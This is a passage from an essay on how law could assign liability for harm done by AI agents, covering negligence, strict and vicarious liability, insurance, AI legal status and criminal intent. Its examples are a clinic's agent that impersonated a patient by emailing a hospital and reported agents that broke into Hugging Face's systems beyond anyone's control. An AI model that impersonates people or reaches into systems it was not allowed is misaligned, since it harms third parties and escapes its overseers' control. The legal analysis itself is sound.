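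Herbosch also wants courts to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, so that the victim would not have to show that a better design was available. This proposal has the same problem as the comparison with a cracked bottle, because every copy of a model has learned from the same data.

These refinements help a victim who can identify a bad batch of data, but not the clinic's patient if the data was as good as anyone could make it. Herbosch's argument is strongest against the claim that courts will be helpless. It is weaker as an answer to harm without fault, which tort law has always largely left victims to bear.

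Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also defends negligence as the main rule, but would add a malfunction doctrine, borrowed from product liability, that might cover her case. If a model does something closely analogous to a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the plaintiff could go before a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Writing to a hospital in a patient's name may well qualify. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful, so the doctrine falls between negligence and strict liability. It gives the developer, which holds the evidence, a strong reason to produce it.

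Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care so that people could recover for economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. American negligence law often gives no remedy for purely financial losses.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the patient would be compensated without having to prove that anyone was careless. The law already imposes it on people who keep wild animals or use explosives, on the reasoning that they should pay for the harm these activities can cause even when done carefully. The European Union's revised product liability rules are similar, but a claimant must still prove that the product was defective.

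Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked for a limited version at a US Senate hearing on September 30, 2026. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that he wanted developers and deployers to be strictly liable for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI-related cyber incident. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he also mentioned damage to critical infrastructure. The clinic's patient might qualify if a court counted an impersonating email as a cyber incident, but Hugging Face probably wouldn't.

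The economic argument for strict liability concerns how much of an activity people undertake. Under a negligence rule, a developer has reason to test properly, but once it has taken reasonable care, it pays nothing for the remaining harm, whether it serves a thousand clinics or a million. Under strict liability, each extra clinic adds to the damages it can expect to pay. This matters for models that very rarely fail in any one session but run millions of sessions a day.

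Ramakrishnan's main reply is that strict liability can drive out agents that do more good than harm. Suppose an agent is worth $100 million a year to society, its developer keeps $15 million of that as profit, and it causes $20 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. A strictly liable developer would lose $5 million a year and withdraw the agent, and society would lose a net benefit of $80 million. Under negligence, the developer would stay in business, but the injured would bear the $20 million. The argument is weak wherever customers would pay higher prices to cover the developer's liability. It is stronger for something like medical research, whose benefits spread far beyond the buyers. Anyone who accepts it still has to explain why the injured should subsidise everyone else.

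Strict liability, like negligence, also fails when the damage exceeds the developer's assets. If a developer with $5 billion in assets runs a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, the expected damage is $500 million. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

Whether the developer or the deployer should be liable depends on which can prevent more harm. The developer can correct the model for everyone, while the deployer decides whether to use an agent for a risky job. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written after the attack on Hugging Face, proposes that whoever runs the model should be liable. For instance, if Google ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware, Google would be liable for what the model did. An advantage of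 this rule is that it covers open models that anyone can download, whose developers may be abroad or have no say in how people use them. But commenters on the post pointed out that a company could avoid paying for harm by putting its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with no assets.

Some American lawmakers have sought to hold the developer responsible instead. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The patient is such a third party because she had a relationship with the clinic but not with the company that trained the model.

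### How liability affects the search for risks

A developer that looks hard for dangers creates evidence against itself, which Ramakrishnan regards as a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits after the fact. Society depends on AI companies to discover what their models might do, because few others have the access or the money, but the risk of being sued gives them a reason not to look or to publish what they find. If the clinic's developer had run one more test and seen a single impersonation, that result would have been the best evidence the patient's lawyers had.

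California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own count of the times it lost control of its agents. A cautious lawyer at another company might conclude that it is safer not to keep such a count.

A comment on the forum post suggests that strict liability would remove the problem. If a company pays whether or not it was careless, evidence that it knew about a danger does not increase what it owes, and finding the danger early may save it money. Under a negligence rule, a company that releases a model after discovering a risk is more likely to be held liable than one that never looked. Courts can partly correct for this by treating a failure to test as careless, but only if they know which tests a careful company would have run.

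Ramakrishnan doesn't think any change to the liability rules can fully solve the problem. Even under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the model caused the harm, and a company's internal records may be the only proof. Records of a known danger can also lead to punitive damages. He therefore wants regulation that applies before harm occurs, in which a government body or neutral experts with real powers check that developers are investigating and reducing risks. Liability and regulation can support each other. If an outside body decides which tests a company runs and receives the results, the company can't protect itself by choosing not to learn about the risks.

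### Vicarious liability

An employer is liable for many of its employees' wrongs even when it was careful, and several writers would treat AI agents in much the same way. The rule can cover even acts that the employer didn't order and that don't serve its purposes. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned the wheels that controlled the water valves of the dry dock where it lay. The dock partly flooded and the ship slid off its supports. The court held the government liable because sailors coming and going across a dock can be expected to do some damage, even if not this damage.

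By the same reasoning, the clinic could be liable for its agent as it would be for a receptionist, because it chose the agent, profits from its work and can expect that work to cause some harm. This vicarious liability is narrower than strict liability for everything the agent causes. If the agent books an ordinary appointment and the patient trips on the clinic's steps, the clinic isn't vicariously liable, because the agent did nothing that would be wrong for a person to do.

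Vicarious liability usually requires a wrong by the employee, and the law doesn't recognise software as able to commit one. A court could address this by asking whether the act would have been wrongful if a person had done it. That test works well for impersonation but badly for carelessness, because agents fail in unfamiliar ways. An agent might read 10,000 medical records without error and then confuse two patients whom no human would mix up. It was careless by the standard of a competent receptionist, but it may have done very well compared with other agents.

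It is also unclear which company is the employer. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), Mihailis Diamantis proposes that a corporation should answer for an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and stands to gain substantially from it. The clinic and the developer might both meet this test. Making the clinic pay first would be easier for the patient, who knows where to find it. But if the fault lies in the model, the clinic can do little except buy from someone else. The developer would then have an incentive to make the model safer only if clinics can tell safe agents from dangerous ones or can recover their losses by contract.

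### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

A small clinic and a new AI company may both lack the money to pay for a lifelong injury. A comment on the forum post mentions an obvious model, the insurance that drivers must buy. Britain has already adapted it for driverless cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was liable. This leaves the work of tracing responsibility to the insurer, which has lawyers and a financial motive to do it, rather than to the victim.

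Insurance can also encourage care. An insurer that charges less to clinics whose agents can't email hospitals gives every clinic a reason to impose that limit. But the insurer needs to know how often different agents cause harm, and it has far less experience with AI agents than with cars. Insurers also rely on losses being mostly independent, as car crashes usually are, but a single fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. A firm that pays a flat premium to pass the whole risk to an insurer may also become less careful.

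A compensation fund works better for harm that nobody can trace to a company. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. People with certain injuries can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. A similar levy on the use of AI agents could pay victims when the operator is anonymous or when several firms' agents caused the harm together. It would do little to prevent accidents, because careful and careless companies would pay the same rate. Varying the rate with each company's record would require the investigations that the fund was meant to make unnecessary.

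### Duties and legal status for AI systems

Sometimes there is no company or person left to hold responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes a hypothetical agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. The paper compares the agent to a ship. Shipowners were often foreign or hidden behind other companies, so maritime law allows a claimant to sue the ship itself. If no owner comes forward to defend it, the court can seize and sell the ship to pay the judgment.

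The paper argues that nobody needs to decide that AI is conscious, just as nobody had to decide this about ships. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an agent could, for example, face sanctions without having a vote. A court could seize the money the agent works with, or "arrest" its software. For this to work, the agent needs a stable address, such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity, so that people know which agent they are suing.

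In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. They want developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to, especially when the agents work for governments. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents so loyal that they commit crimes no human subordinate would agree to. Such a duty would also let courts find that the clinic's agent broke the law by impersonating the patient. The people behind the agent could then be answerable for what it did, much as employers are for what their employees do.

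The main objection to giving AI legal status is that doing so could shield the people who made the AI. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, quoted by the California Senate Rules Committee, warns against any development that would let those who profited from AI avoid liability for its consequences. A developer might put each agent into its own legal entity with $1,000 in the bank and tell the patient to sue that entity.

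How far this objection applies depends on whether the agent's liability replaces human liability or adds to it. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal doesn't require releasing anyone from liability, and suing a ship doesn't release an owner who was at fault. Lawmakers could also refuse to register an agent without insurance or a minimum sum of money. The comparison with ships is weaker when it comes to seizure, because a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, while an agent may own nothing and have other copies that keep running after a court seizes one. Legal status therefore seems most useful for wealthy agents with no owner, of which there are few, and least useful for the clinic's agent, whose owner is easy to find.

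### Offences that require intent

All these rules concern money. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, so it may not apply when no human has one. American hacking law, for example, assumes that a human intended the break-in, according to *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026).

Ohm illustrated the problem to the Senate with a thought experiment in which "OpenAI employee" replaces "AI agent" in any of the long reports on what OpenAI's agents did in the summer. The result "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", according to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. As written, with an AI agent as the actor, the reports do not describe a guilty mind.

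The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only intentional access, and Johnson reports that prosecutors must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. When the attack began, nobody at OpenAI knew that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider charges under the current law. One part of the Act covers people who recklessly cause damage, but only if they broke in intentionally.

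Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, thinks repetition changes this. The first company whose agents hacked someone could say it had no idea they might. After the third or fourth incident, he argues, another one is at least "knowing". His argument has some merit, but it stretches the meaning of "knowing". A construction company that builds fifty towers knows that some worker will probably die, but nobody concludes that it knowingly killed the one who did. Knowing that a kind of accident will happen is good evidence of recklessness, and whether recklessness is enough depends on the offence.

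The forum post proposes the most radical solution, counting the AI's intent as the intent of whoever deployed it. OpenAI would then be guilty as though the company itself had hacked Hugging Face. One critic replied that if his dog bites someone he should pay the medical bills, but it would be absurd to treat him as though he had bitten the victim himself. The poster answered that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. Other critics noted that prosecutors rarely charge a company over one employee's misconduct. They charge the employee, who may go to prison and will lose the job. With an AI agent there is no such person, so applying the rules for employees would leave out the punishment those rules mostly rely on.

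Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a more conventional change, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Hawley wants AI firms to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). 葉 (2026) reports in a Taiwanese news article, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, that developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Operators would likewise be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage.

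The bill's "should have known" standard replaces the question of intent with a question about care, which an investigator can answer from test results and emails. But "should have known" is the language of negligence, and many lawyers dislike imprisoning people for negligence. Murphy has said that executives could face jail. The bill would still leave a truly careful developer unpunished, which is surely correct, because nobody should be convicted if nobody did anything wrong.

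Civil claims are another way round the problem. Ohm suggested amending the Act so that people could sue developers and deployers for losses when an agent commits a cyberattack. Liu reports that on September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law. The nonprofit is seeking an order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

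An order of this kind may achieve more than damages would, because damages depend on the harm that occurred and so give a company only a weak incentive to correct dangerous behaviour that happened to do little harm. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face says the attackers reached five customer datasets and affected no other customer-facing models or data. If OpenAI had to pay only for that harm, it might owe little, even though the same behaviour aimed at a hospital could have been disastrous.

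### Compensation and deserved blame

Strict liability or compulsory insurance could pay for the patient's treatment and lost earnings, and give the developer and the clinic reasons to prevent another impersonation. Neither scheme requires proof that anyone behaved badly. But paying under such a rule doesn't make the clinic blameworthy, just as paying for a driver's accident doesn't make a careful employer blameworthy. The clinic's blame depends partly on what its manager knew in 2026, which a law passed in 2027 can't change.

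This may not matter much to Königs, provided that victims are compensated and accidents become rarer. Danaher's concern remains, because an insurer's payment is a poor substitute for seeing a wrongdoer punished, and people left dissatisfied may look for someone to blame anyway. The receptionist who typed the request is the easiest person to blame. Compensating victims promptly under no-fault rules reduces the pressure to prove her at fault, which is a moral advantage as well as a practical one.

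People can also owe something without deserving blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Onlookers will try to comfort him, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than they did. The people at the clinic are in a similar position, though further from the injury. Unlike an insurer, the manager can visit the patient, tell her exactly what the agent did, say how the clinic has changed its use of agents, and apologise.
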